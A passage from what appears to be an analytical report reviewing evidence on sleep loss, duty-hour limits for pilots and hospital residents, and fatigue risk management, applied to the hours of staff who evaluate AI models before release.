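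Signs of sleep pressure in the brain fitted the model better. On 10 of the 14 days, the researchers recorded brain waves that indicate sleepiness, and these did not contradict the model's predictions. *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction* likewise found little evidence that the drive to sleep accumulates over repeated short nights. The model may therefore describe sleep pressure correctly but predict performance poorly. Borbély and his colleagues designed it to explain the timing and depth of sleep, and other researchers later used it to predict alertness. Van Dongen and colleagues suspected that a third, unidentified process also affects performance.

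They proposed a simpler equation for lapses, in which impairment is proportional to total sleep debt:

Lapses above normal = a × (need × days − total sleep)

Here "need" is the number of hours of sleep a person needs each day, and "a" is the number of lapses each lost hour causes in that person. The estimated average need was 8.2 hours. Someone who needs that much and sleeps for five hours a day has a sleep debt of 22.4 hours after one week and 44.8 after two. In this equation, the second week adds as much impairment as the first, whereas in the two-process model it adds almost none.

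The equation explained 82.6 percent of the variation in the data when the researchers gave each person their own sleep need and sensitivity, but only 21.9 percent when everyone had the same values. The estimated standard deviation of sleep need, 2.6 hours, is suspiciously large. Two standard deviations either side of the average would give needs from 3 to 13.4 hours a night, so the estimate probably reflects other differences between people as well. The equation also has no upper limit on impairment, so although it fits two weeks of data, it is unsuitable for predicting impairment over two months.

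The time constants of the two-process model are uncertain too. *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* (Dijk, 2026) reviews 40 years of experiments on people and finds that the constants depend on which brain waves researchers measure. For the slowest waves, the constant for time awake is 4.6 hours instead of 18.2. Some researchers have revised the constant for sleep from 4.2 hours to 2.2 or less. With a constant of 2.2 hours, sleep pressure on waking after a week of five-hour nights would be 0.07 instead of 0.22. As Dijk points out, faster recovery would mean that losing the last hours of a night matters less. It would also make sleep pressure level off even sooner, so the model could not explain the continuing decline in Van Dongen's experiment.

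Dijk also notes that experiments show the body clock promotes wakefulness most strongly in the evening, not in the afternoon as the model's designers assumed. Someone who decides at 9 p.m. to work through the night does so at this peak, and may therefore overestimate how alert they will be a few hours later.

### Models that add a slower process

Later models account for the continuing decline by adding a process that changes over days or weeks. *Modeling the adenosine system as a modulator of cognitive performance* describes one based on adenosine, a chemical that builds up in the brain during wakefulness and makes people sleepy. In this model, adenosine rises and falls quickly, while the number of receptors it acts on increases slowly over many short nights. The same amount of adenosine then has a larger effect, so performance can keep getting worse after adenosine has levelled off. Because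 the number of receptors also falls slowly, the model can explain why people remain impaired after two or three nights of recovery sleep. It closely fitted average PVT results from experiments on both total and partial sleep loss.

The SAFTE model (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue and Task Effectiveness) came out of US military research, and airlines also use it. It represents a person's ability to perform as a reservoir that drains at a steady rate while they are awake and refills while they sleep, faster when it is low. The model then adjusts for the time of day and for grogginess after waking, and gives a score for how effective the person is likely to be.

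A reservoir that refills faster when low has the same limitation as the two-process model, because under moderately short sleep it settles at a lower level and stays there. Researchers therefore proposed letting the reservoir's capacity shrink slowly over a series of short nights and recover slowly afterwards. In the revised model, someone who has slept too little for two weeks cannot refill the reservoir completely in one night.

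The added process makes these models more realistic, but researchers introduced it to explain results they already had. Predicting the results of a new experiment would be a better test. Even a model that accurately predicts average lapses can be badly wrong about one person, because people differ so much. The models also predict fatigue from hours of sleep, so an AI company that entered only its staff's working hours would have to guess how long they slept, which is the most important input.

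### What experiments could show about release decisions

The participants in these experiments were mostly young adults who worked alone on unfamiliar tasks. Their age may not matter much. *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* found that sleep loss affected younger and older adults differently on measures of falling asleep, but only slightly differently on its other measures.

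Experience is harder to account for. A practised evaluator may need less attention to read a familiar kind of result, and so could still work well when tired. But experience also gives people firm expectations, and the research on feedback suggests that tired people are slow to give up what they have learned. None of these experiments shows which effect is stronger.

Working in a group should help if tired people miss things independently. Suppose a rested reviewer has a 10 percent chance of missing a crucial result. Two rested reviewers working independently would both miss it 1 percent of the time. If fatigue during a release sprint doubled each person's chance to 20 percent, both would miss it 4 percent of the time, which is four times as often but still much less often than one rested reviewer working alone. The benefit shrinks if the two discuss the result before forming their own views,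 or miss it for the same reason. These percentages are illustrative, because the experiments measured individuals.

Researchers could directly test whether short sleep affects a considered group decision. They could randomly assign teams of experienced evaluators to sleep either normally or five hours a night for a week, then give each team a realistic file on a model, with one late result that contradicts the rest. They would count how many teams changed their recommendation. The experiment would not show how often real evaluators are that tired.

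Such an experiment would have to be large, because each team produces only one decision. If 80 percent of rested teams and 50 percent of tired teams responded correctly, researchers would need nearly 40 teams in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With four people per team, that is about 300 experienced evaluators. An AI company is unlikely to spare that many, so researchers may have to start with people who make similar decisions in other fields.

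## Field evidence on duty hours, accidents and the effect of the rules

Accident records and studies of working crews cover real flights, with experienced pilots and the distractions that laboratories leave out. But researchers don't assign which pilots are tired, so tired crews may differ from rested ones in other ways, such as flying more often at night.

### How often investigators name fatigue

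The National Academies' 2011 report on commuting examined the 863 US airline accidents from 1982 to 2010 for which the NTSB had determined a probable cause. It searched the causes and contributing factors for words such as "fatigue", "tired" and "sleep", and discarded the many references to metal fatigue. Nine accidents remained, about 1 percent, and two of those were fatal.

This is probably an undercount, since it leaves out the Colgan crash, for example. The earliest of the nine accidents happened in 1993, eleven years into the period, which suggests that the NTSB became more willing to cite fatigue. The committee also noted that nobody knows how many pilots were just as tired on flights that landed safely, so the count cannot be used to estimate how much fatigue raises the risk of an accident.

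The nine cases give some idea of which accidents a limit on hours might prevent. The NTSB named the duty-time rules as a contributing factor in two of them: the crash of a cargo DC-8 at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba, in 1993, and a regional jet's runway overrun at Traverse City, Michigan, in 2007.

The captain in the 2007 Cleveland overrun, by contrast, had been on duty for less than ten hours. He suffered from insomnia and had slept about one hour in the previous 32. His airline had warned him about his absences a month earlier, and he flew because he thought he could be fired for cancelling. A duty limit would not have stopped him from flying, but a way to call in fatigued without risking his job might have. Three of the nine accidents involved cargo flights, which Part 117 exempts.

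### Accidents in the later hours of a duty

To find out whether long duties are riskier, researchers have to compare accidents with ordinary flying. Goode (2003), an FAA economist, did this for the agency in *Are pilots at risk of accidents due to fatigue?* He found 55 accidents from 1978 to 1999 that involved human factors, caused at least substantial damage or serious injury, and had a record of the pilots' activities in the previous 72 hours. He compared them with one month of captains' work schedules from ten airlines in 1999.

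Goode divided duty periods into bands of hours, so a 14-hour duty adds three hours to the first band and two to the last. He then divided each band's share of accidents by its share of all the hours captains worked. If time on duty made no difference to accident risk, every ratio would be close to 1.

| Hour of the duty period | Captains' hours | Accidents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 430,136 | 15 | 0.79 |
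| 4–6 | 405,205 | 15 | 0.84 |
| 7–9 | 285,728 | 14 | 1.11 |
| 10–12 | 109,820 | 8 | 1.65 |
| 13 or later | 12,072 | 3 | 5.62 |

Goode found that the accident rate per hour worked was about seven times as high from the 13th hour of duty onward as in the first three hours. The statistical test showed that a pattern this strong would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

But the most striking ratio depends on three accidents. If time on duty had no effect, the last band would have had about half an accident. Three is clearly more, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.2 to 16. With one accident fewer, the ratio would have been 3.8 instead of 5.62. The same three accidents account for about three-quarters of Goode's test statistic, and the test is unreliable when the expected number is so small. Combining the last two bands gives a more reliable result. There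 were 11 accidents from the tenth hour onwards, when about 5.4 would be expected, so the risk was about double, with an interval for the ratio from just above 1 to about 3.4.

Other features of the data could exaggerate the increase. For nine of the ten airlines, Goode used planned duty hours, but the accident data used the hours pilots had actually worked. Delays turn some planned 12-hour duties into 13-hour ones, so pilots probably worked more late hours than the table shows. Most of the danger in a flight comes at take-off and landing, and the last hour or two of a duty usually includes a landing, whether or not the pilot is tired. Goode warned that comparing two decades of accidents with one month of schedules might be a mistake, although he thought working patterns had changed little.

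His study therefore supports limiting duty hours, but it does not help much in choosing the limit, because he found that the risk rose fairly steadily, with no sudden jump.

Surveys can cover many more events than accident records can. *Duty hours and incidents in flight among commercial airline pilots* (2016) surveyed 954 European pilots about fatigue and found that their answers fitted a model linking duty hours to incidents. Because the same pilots reported both their fatigue and their experiences at one time, the survey cannot establish that long hours caused the incidents.

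### Why crash counts cannot show whether a rule worked

Nine fatigue accidents in 29 years is about one every three years. If a new rule halved that rate, even a researcher who knew the old rate exactly would need more than 60 years of data to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. If the rule prevented every such accident, almost ten years would have to pass without one before luck became an unlikely explanation. The true number is probably higher, which would shorten both periods, but only if investigators could identify the additional accidents.

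During those decades, airlines would also change their aircraft, training and procedures. The National Academies' report describes many other defences between a tired pilot and a crash. Pilots check each other's actions and use checklists, automatic systems warn them of high ground or a stall, and air traffic controllers watch for errors. These defences make it hard to detect the benefit of any one rule, so researchers measure sleep, sleepiness and reaction times instead of relying on accident counts.

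### Part 117 after ten years

The best test of Part 117 would have measured pilots' sleep and alertness before and after January 2014, using cargo pilots, who were exempt, as a comparison group. If passenger pilots had become more alert while cargo pilots had not, the rule would have been a likely reason. The evidence that airlines and unions cite is weaker and mostly concerns compliance.

Fewer than 1 percent of flight duty periods at United Airlines exceeded the limit by the half-hour that requires a report to the FAA, one of the airline's fatigue managers said in ALPA's *Fatigue Management Seminar*. Roughly 25 flights a day came within 45 minutes of the limit, and the company and the pilot discussed whether to extend the duty, find another crew or cancel the flight. The limits therefore influence daily decisions, but these figures do not show whether pilots are less tired than they were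 under the old rules.

NASA's short-haul study measured fatigue directly. Pilots performed worse, felt more tired and slept longer after every type of trip, including those that didn't disrupt the body clock, although ALPA reports that the differences were small. The extra sleep suggests they had lost sleep during the trip. But the study compares pilots only before and after a trip, so it doesn't show whether the rule changed their fatigue.

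### Night flights under the European limits

When the European Union adopted new limits in 2014, it instructed its regulator, EASA, to keep reviewing whether they worked. *A Large-Scale European Union Study of Aircrew Fatigue* (Sallinen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2020) reports the main results on night duties. Between July 2017 and February 2018, 265 pilots and 127 cabin crew from 24 airlines wore wrist monitors and recorded their sleep and duties for up to 14 days. They rated their sleepiness on the nine-point Karolinska scale about 15 minutes before each descent began. The researchers counted a rating of 7 ("sleepy, but no effort to keep awake") or above as high fatigue.

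| Type of duty | Probability of high fatigue before descent |
|---|---|
| Day | 15% |
| Early start | 19% |
| Late finish | 31% |
| Night, all | 34% |
| Night, 10 hours or less | 32% |
| Night, more than 10 hours | 41% |
| Night, covering all of 2 a.m. to 6 a.m. | 42% |

High fatigue was more than twice as common on night duties as on day duties, even though both were legal. Working through the whole window of circadian low seemed to matter more than working past the tenth hour. When the researchers compared one duty per person, long and short nights had the same average rating, 5.4, but the comparison was too small to rule out a real difference. Crews also napped on 27 percent of the long nights and 10 percent of the short ones, which could have hidden some of the effect of length.

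A second, third or later night duty in a row was hardly worse than night duties in general (35 percent compared with 34). This may not count against the FAA's limit on consecutive nights, which the agency based on modelling, because the study relied on ratings. In Van Dongen's experiment, ratings largely failed to reflect people's growing impairment, so this study could have missed the build-up that the limit addresses.

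EASA concluded that fixed limits alone were "not sufficient to prevent high fatigue during night flights". The European rules already required airlines to manage fatigue risk on night duties of more than ten hours. After the study, the EU extended this requirement to all night duties and late finishes.

The study supports the claim that legal night duties can be very tiring. It cannot show how much fatigue the limits prevented, because everyone in it worked under the same rules. The participants may also have been unusual, since only 392 of the 1,634 people who registered took part. The researchers also excluded airlines that used exceptions to the limits, and crews at those airlines could have been more tired.

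### Long days, standby and a reaction test that failed

EASA then commissioned a second study of other duties, including daytime duties of more than 13 hours. A literature review for EASA included 46 studies, but none were relevant to the long daytime duties. The results of the second study appeared in several reports called *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitations (FTL2.0)*. In one, Sallinen, Åkerstedt and colleagues (2025) put the probability of high fatigue at 40 percent for duties of more than 13 hours that began between 6 a.m. and 1:29 p.m. That is about the same as for long night duties, but the estimate is based on only about 30 duties.

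The study had even less data on crews called in from standby at home, with only 16 duties from 12 people. European rules are meant to stop standby and flight duty together from keeping anyone awake for more than 18 hours. Only one rating reached the threshold for high fatigue, and the ratings were more closely related to how much people had slept than to how long they had been awake. If that holds in a larger sample, a cap on waking hours would give little protection to someone who had slept badly before being called, and an employer who wanted to protect them would have to ask about sleep.

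Pilots in both studies also took a short version of the PVT, the reaction test from the laboratory experiments. Their results did not differ between tiring duties and comparison duties. The 2025 report concluded that unsupervised reaction tests are not a useful way to assess duty limits. Another possible explanation is that crews felt much more tired on night duties but could still react almost as fast.

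The report defends the ratings with evidence from driving experiments. Almost half of drivers showed a significantly higher risk of an accident or erratic driving within minutes of rating themselves 7, and nearly all did at 8 or 9. These results are a reason to take the ratings seriously, but they do not show how likely a pilot who reports a 7 is to make a dangerous mistake. They also give AI companies a reason to be cautious about testing tired employees at their desks, since a normal score may not mean they are fit to work.

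In another of the reports, Roelen, Marsman and van Drongelen (2025) judged the basic design of the limits sound, because longer duties and more flights each increased fatigue. But they warned that tighter limits "could be ineffective" because so many factors interact, and recommended measures that suit each operation. That warning is hard to reconcile with their statement that restricting duty length and the number of flights can reduce the probability of high fatigue. Their results support managing other factors as well as hours, but are weaker evidence that shorter hours would be ineffective.

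Crews already manage some of the risk themselves. In the second study, 38 percent of pilots had used controlled rest, a short nap in the pilot's seat while a colleague flies. European rules allow it for unexpected fatigue, but in almost 30 percent of cases pilots used it because they expected to be tired. NLR's *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitation for Aircrew Members* (2025) reports recommendations that airlines also be able to plan such rest for predictable fatigue, and that they apply fatigue risk management to every duty of ten hours or more.

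### Whether fatigue risk management systems work

Advice to rely more on fatigue risk management would be stronger if researchers had shown that whole systems work. *How effective are Fatigue Risk Management Systems (FRMS)?* (Sprajcer, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) looked for such evidence in all industries and reviewed 231 documents. Of these, 92 only described systems or gave guidance, and 117 studied individual components.

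The evidence for some components is encouraging. Organisations that assessed rosters in advance tended to have less fatigue and fewer injuries, and studies also supported training and naps at work. Other components have had little testing. The review found only one study of fatigue reporting, which is central to an FRMS. In that study, reports revealed hazards the organisation had not known about.

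Just five documents evaluated a whole programme:

| Workers | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian firefighters | Stations with and without the programme, assigned at random | Better sleep, less daytime sleepiness | Self-reports only |
| Intensive care nurses | Before and after | Less fatigue and sleepiness | Conference abstract, self-reported results |
| Drivers in Canada and the US | Before and after | More sleep, fewer safety events | No risk assessment in the programme |
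| Road transport companies | Interviews with 12 organisations | Between two and six reported each benefit | Opinions, no measurements |
| Airline crews | 80 long-haul flights, with an FRMS or under standard rules | No worse with an FRMS | No accident data |

Risk assessment is the core of an FRMS, but only the interviews and the airline study clearly involved systems that included it. The airline study used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether one method is worse than another by more than a margin chosen in advance. It compared crews' sleep in flight, cognitive test scores and own ratings of fatigue. The study showed only that the crews were about equally rested and alert, although Sprajcer and colleagues describe the FRMS flights as equally safe. The finding on rest and alertness is still useful because it is close to what an airline has to show its regulator.

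The review argues that if the components work separately, it is reasonable to assume that they work together. This is plausible, but the components depend on each other. An accurate prediction that a roster will be exhausting is no use if managers ignore it, and an airline with good software can still punish people who report fatigue. The review also has no direct evidence on whether fixed limits or a risk-based system works better, because none of its 34 documents on working-hours rules compared the two.

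The reviewers recommended requiring no extra measures from an organisation that stays within conservative limits, but requiring one that wants longer hours to assess and reduce the added risk. They warned that a small company with few resources could otherwise use an FRMS to escape limits without managing fatigue. They expected definitive evidence to take another five to ten years.

### India's new limits and the IndiGo cancellations

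Fixed limits can also fail if an employer has too few staff to comply with them. In January 2024, India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), announced stricter rules for pilots. After airlines objected, it delayed the rules and phased them in. From July 2025, pilots had to get 48 hours of weekly rest instead of 36. From November, the rules counted 5 a.m. to 6 a.m. as night and cut the night landings allowed per pilot from six to two.

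IndiGo, which carries more than half of India's domestic passengers, did not have enough pilots to fly its winter schedule under the November rules. In early December it cancelled thousands of flights, including more than 1,000 on 5 December, according to press reports. The DGCA then exempted the airline from the new night limits until 10 February 2026. It also withdrew, for all airlines, a ban on counting leave as weekly rest. The government ordered IndiGo to cut its schedule by 10 percent. In January 2026 the DGCA fined the airline about 222 million rupees (roughly $2.4 million) after an inquiry blamed it for leaving too little slack in its operations and preparing poorly for the rules.

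Other Indian airlines had to follow the same rules and did not have disruption on this scale, and IndiGo had known about the rules for almost two years, so the cancellations do not show that the limits were too strict. But once passengers were stranded, the regulator suspended protections against night fatigue at the airline where crews were probably under the most pressure. An AI company that adopted limits without hiring enough evaluation staff could also have to choose, just before a launch, between delaying it and suspending the limits, and it could exempt itself without a regulator's permission.

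## Trials of shorter shifts for hospital doctors

Researchers have tested shorter shifts for hospital residents in randomized trials, on a scale nobody has attempted with airline crews. Residents are qualified doctors who train in a specialty by working in a hospital, where they interpret tests, decide on treatment and often work through the night. The body that accredits their training in the United States capped their hours. Residents' work is also more like evaluating an AI model than flying is, because much of it is judging evidence. In 1971, researchers reported that interns (first-year residents) made almost twice as many errors reading electrocardiograms after a shift of 24 hours or more as after a night's sleep.

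In 2003 the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) limited residents to 80 hours a week. A single shift could still last 24 hours, plus up to six more for certain duties. In 2011 the ACGME cut interns' shifts to 16 hours, but in 2017 it withdrew that limit and again allowed shifts of 24 to 28 hours. By comparison, Part 117 limits pilots to 60 hours of flight duty a week.

### Fewer errors with an extra intern

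*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital, just before the 80-hour limit took effect. On the traditional schedule, three interns took turns staying overnight, and a shift could last 34 hours. On the new schedule, four interns shared the work, and shifts lasted at most about 16 hours. The scheduled week fell from 77–81 hours to 60–63. Each intern worked both schedules, one in each unit, and the researchers chose the pairings at random.

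Doctors followed the interns day and night, for 5,888 hours in total. Two reviewers who did not know which schedule the interns were on then classified each suspected error. They counted an error as serious if it harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so. Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the new one, a rate 36 percent higher with long shifts. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Weekly Work Hours on Sleep and Attentional Failures* (Lockley, Cronin and colleagues, 2004) studied 20 interns on both schedules. On the new schedule, they worked nearly 20 hours less a week, slept almost an hour more a day and had fewer lapses of attention.

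Diagnostic errors, which include misreading a test, differed most between the schedules. Interns made three on the new schedule and 24 on the traditional one, where the rate was 5.6 times as high. A later review, *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education*, mistakenly applies that figure to medical errors in general. Because interns made only three diagnostic errors on the new schedule, the true ratio could be much smaller or larger.

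The trial did not establish that the new schedule reduced harm to patients. Interns' errors caused 20.9 injuries per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 16.5 on the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. For all staff together, the rates were almost identical. But the trial had only an 11 percent chance of detecting a 25 percent difference in injuries caused by interns' errors.

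Colleagues also caught about half of the interns' serious errors before they reached a patient. In one case, an intern miscalculated a patient's fluid balance by a factor of 100 and reported that the patient was stable. A nurse worried about how the patient looked, and a senior resident redid the calculation.

The new schedule required a third more interns. Four interns working 60–63 hours a week provide 240–252 hours in total, slightly more than the 231–243 hours from three interns working 77–81. The trial is therefore good evidence for shorter shifts when a hospital has enough staff to cover them.

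### Two trials of the rules themselves

Two later trials tested the ACGME's rules by randomly assigning whole training programmes. In the FIRST trial (Flexibility in Duty Hour Requirements for Surgical Trainees), published in 2016, Bilimoria and colleagues assigned 117 surgical programmes either to follow the 2011 limits or to use more flexible ones. About 9 percent of patients in each group died or had a serious complication. The ACGME withdrew the 16-hour limit in 2017.

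That result is weak evidence about tired surgeons, because most first-year surgical residents spend less than half their time in the operating room. The researchers also let each hospital choose how to arrange its shifts, and did not record how many patients each resident had.

The iCOMPARE trial covered 63 internal-medicine programmes in 2015–16. *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules* (Silber, Bellini and colleagues, 2019) found no significant difference in deaths within 30 days between the 16-hour limit and flexible rules, according to AHRQ PSNet's 2019 page of the same title. An earlier part of the trial, published in 2018, found no significant difference in the time interns spent on direct patient care.

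iCOMPARE was a non-inferiority trial, like the study of long-haul crews under an FRMS. Its researchers could conclude that flexible rules did not raise the death rate by more than one percentage point. An increase of half a point would pass that test, but it would mean 50 extra deaths among 10,000 patients. The flexible programmes did not meet the non-inferiority standard for readmissions within 30 days or for prolonged hospital stays.

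The bigger problem for studying fatigue is that the two groups of interns slept almost the same amount. *Sleep and Alertness in a Duty-Hour Flexibility Trial in Internal Medicine* (Basner, Asch and colleagues, 2019) measured their sleep, and HealthDay (2019) reported averages of 6.85 hours under the flexible rules and 7.03 under the standard ones, a gap of about 11 minutes. The flexible rules allowed long shifts without requiring them, and the 80-hour week applied to everyone. iCOMPARE therefore gives regulators some evidence about relaxing this particular rule, but very little about how sleep loss affects patients.

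The trials also measured different outcomes. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* recommends separating errors without consequences from definitive outcomes such as deaths. If nurses and senior doctors catch many of the extra errors that tired interns make, long shifts could raise the error count, as in Boston, without a detectable effect on deaths.

### More errors with more patients per doctor

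Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020) then repeated the error-counting method in six paediatric intensive care units, in a trial called ROSTERS, reported in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*. They expected shorter shifts to reduce errors again. Each unit spent eight months on a schedule that included shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one that limited shifts to 16 hours, in random order. The trial covered 7,099 admissions and 72,102 hours of observation.

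Residents slept more on the shorter schedule, averaging 52.9 hours a week compared with 49.1 on the long shifts. They slept less than four hours on 9 percent of days, compared with 25 percent, and did better on tests of alertness. But they made serious errors more often, at 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0. Adjusted for differences between hospitals and periods, the error rate was 53 percent higher on the shorter schedule (95 percent confidence interval, 37 to 72 percent).

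Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the residents were better rested. An airline or company that tracked only sleep and reaction times would have judged this schedule a success.

Landrigan and his colleagues suspected that workload was the cause. Each resident had an average of 6.7 patients on the long shifts and 8.8 on the short ones, an increase of 31 percent. With short shifts, residents' working week was about 10 percent shorter and the units had 7 percent more patient-days, which together would have raised the number of patients per resident by roughly 18 percent. The rest of the increase probably came from how hospitals filled their rosters. In the 2004 trial, the extra intern had kept the daily workload steady.

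The researchers then tried to estimate the effect of shorter shifts with workload held constant. The answer depended on how they put workload into the calculation:

| Treatment of patients per resident | Error rate on short shifts, relative to long shifts |
|---|---|
| Left out (main analysis) | 1.53 |
| Exact number | 0.54 |
| Divided into four groups | 0.74 |
| Divided into three groups | 1.32 |

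A figure below 1 means fewer errors on the short shifts. The estimates run from almost half as many errors to a third more, and the researchers acknowledged that their model was unstable. One likely reason is that they calculated one workload figure for each hospital on each schedule, which gave them only 12 values. Workload also changed at the same time as the schedule, so the two effects are hard to separate. French guidelines from 2025, *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, report no difference between the schedules after adjustment, a firmer conclusion than the results support.

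The main result would remain valid even if the adjustment were stable. It shows what happened when six units adopted shorter shifts with the staffing they arranged, and a manager planning to do the same should take it seriously. The adjusted analysis applies to a hospital that keeps workload constant. The Boston trial is better evidence for that case because the hospital actually added an intern.

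The results also varied widely between hospitals. Errors rose by about half in one unit, more than doubled in another and were almost six times as frequent in a third. They fell by 76 percent in a fourth, and the other two units had no clear difference. The three units where errors rose had the most patients per resident to begin with, and the unit where they fell had the fewest. This fits the workload explanation, but the researchers looked for the pattern after seeing the results, and there were only six hospitals.

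A sixfold increase is also hard to attribute to the schedule alone. Subtracting residents' errors from each total suggests that other errors in the units rose too, from about 52 to 84 per 1,000 patient-days, although the researchers had changed only the residents' shifts. In Boston, errors that did not involve interns had hardly changed. Overloaded residents may have left more work to nurses and senior doctors. Or the people collecting the data, who knew which schedule was running, may have recorded more errors while the shorter shifts were in place. Reviewers who did not know the schedule made the final classification, but they could only classify incidents that someone had recorded.

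### Passing a patient to the next doctor

A patient still needs care when a doctor's shift ends, whereas a flight is normally over before the crew goes off duty. Landrigan and colleagues pointed out in 2004 that hospitals that shorten shifts without hiring must either give each doctor more patients or pass patients between doctors more often. Either change can cause errors. The doctor who takes over may not know what the previous one noticed, tried or meant to check.

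To help with handovers, the Boston researchers scheduled an hour's overlap each evening and designed a form for interns to record what the next person needed to know. Interns never fully adopted the form, and some night interns did not know the history of patients who had arrived that day. Errors still fell, so better rest and steady staffing seem to have outweighed the poor handovers.

In ROSTERS, the number of patients handed over each evening rose in all six units, but errors rose in only three. Landrigan and colleagues concluded that handovers were unlikely to explain the overall result. The extra handovers might still have done harm only in hospitals that managed them badly, although the researchers saw no obvious such pattern.

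I-PASS, the best-known method for making hospital handovers safer, gives doctors a fixed order to follow: how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a list of things to do, and what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then sums up what they heard so that the outgoing doctor can correct misunderstandings. After Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS in nine training programmes in the United States and Canada, medical errors fell by 23 percent and preventable injuries by 30 percent, according to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*.

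Those figures are for a whole package of measures that included the checklist, and *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* describes the link as an association. Later studies have mostly confirmed that staff pass on more of the required information. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 handovers and found that eight of nine elements were still better after 18 months, but found no significant change in readmissions or the complications it compared. An audit in Sudan, *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, also reported better handovers, in a hospital system short of money and supplies.

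The difficulty is getting people to keep using the method. *Addition of CORES* cites a 2016 study in which an electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73 to 96 percent and halved communication errors. But the interns in Boston also had a computerised form, so providing one is not enough.

### What later reviews add

The largest recent review, *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025), covered 108 studies, including eight randomised trials. Across all the studies the reviewers could pool, the odds of a patient dying within 30 days were 11 percent lower after hospitals shortened shifts. The randomised trials showed no such benefit (relative risk 1.02). When the reviewers excluded studies that ran for more than five years, the benefit outside surgery also disappeared.

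Improvements in medicine over those years are a likely explanation, because many of the studies compared patients before and after a rule changed. The review's most favourable result, 16 percent lower odds of death with shifts of 16 hours or less, has the same weakness. The reviewers judged 95 percent of the observational studies and seven of the eight trials to be at high risk of bias.

The evidence that shorter shifts help the doctors themselves is more encouraging, though it also comes largely from observational studies. In a study by Weaver and colleagues, cited by Daitch and colleagues, interns' car crashes fell by 24 percent under the 2011 limits, and their injuries from needles and other sharp instruments fell by more than 40 percent.

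A Canadian trial by Parshuram and colleagues compared shifts of 12, 16 and 24 hours in intensive care and found no difference in harm to patients or in residents' wellbeing. But *Comparative Efficacy of Interventions for Burnout in Physician Residents* lists only 17 residents on the 12-hour schedule and 15 on the 24-hour one, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

Hospitals have also struggled to staff shorter shifts. In 2023 Israel began a pilot in which some hospitals cut residents' shifts from 26 hours to between 19 and 21. Daitch and colleagues cite reports that some of those hospitals went back to 24-hour shifts for lack of staff, money and supervisors. They recommend introducing future limits hospital by hospital in a random order, so that researchers can compare hospitals that have changed with those still waiting.

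### What carries over to other expert work

Work compression is the finding most likely to apply outside medicine, because capping hours does not reduce the amount of work. If an AI company limits hours before a fixed launch date without adding staff or dropping tests, its evaluation staff will have to work faster and may make more mistakes, even if they sleep better.

Handovers should be easier to avoid at an AI lab than in a hospital, because an analyst can usually stop for the night and continue with the same test results in the morning. Security incidents are an exception.

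The trials are less informative about ordinary overtime, because they compared shifts of 24 hours or more with shifts of up to 16, and even the shorter ones would be a very long day in an office. In a British study closer to the choice most employers face, interns limited to 48 hours a week were less likely to make errors than those limited to 56. *The effects of resident work hours*, which reports this result, nevertheless judged the evidence on safety inconclusive overall.

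The errors also differ. On the traditional schedule in the Boston trial, about three-quarters of the interns' serious errors involved ordering or giving drugs, blood or fluids, and many AI evaluators do nothing comparable. Diagnostic errors are more like the errors evaluators could make, but the trial recorded only 27 of them.

Residents may also cope with lost sleep better than other people. *Delinking resident duty hours* describes a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which sleep loss impaired residents' performance less than non-doctors'. Residents may have had more practice at working while tired, or people who become doctors may tolerate sleep loss better to begin with, so it is unclear whether staff at AI labs would have the same advantage.

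All of these trials changed trainees' hours and left the hours of the senior doctors who supervise them unchanged. Those senior doctors review a trainee's conclusions and take responsibility for the decision, so their role is the closest in a hospital to that of a release approver.

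## Limits for people who check and approve rather than operate

Airlines, like hospitals, depend on people who check work and approve decisions. A dispatcher helps decide whether a flight should leave, an inspector signs off a repair, and an engineer certifies that an aircraft's design is safe. These jobs have more in common with evaluating an AI model than flying does. US regulators limit the hours of some of these people strictly, some loosely and some not at all:

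| Job | Longest time on duty | Minimum rest | Regular time off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight dispatcher | 10 hours in a row | 8 hours, if scheduled for more than 10 in 24 | 24 hours in 7 days, or the monthly equivalent |
| Tower controller (regulation) | 10 hours in a row | 8 hours, if working more than 10 in 24 | 24 hours in 7 days |
| Controller (FAA's internal order, 2026) | 10 hours of controlling traffic per shift | 10 hours, or 12 after a midnight shift | 30 hours in 7 days |
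| Mechanic or inspector | No limit | No minimum | 24 hours in 7 days, or the monthly equivalent |
| Engineer certifying a design | None found | None found | None found |

### Dispatchers

A dispatcher plans flights from the ground and follows them until they land. eCFR's *Certificate required* describes the dispatcher as sharing responsibility with the captain for operational control of a flight. On international flights, the two are jointly responsible for planning the flight and deciding whether to delay it.

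The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aircraft dispatcher duty time limitations* protects dispatchers' time to review evidence as well as their time to rest. The airline must start a dispatcher's shift early enough for the dispatcher to study the weather along a route before releasing any aircraft. The dispatcher then stays on duty until each flight ends or leaves their jurisdiction, or until another qualified dispatcher takes over.

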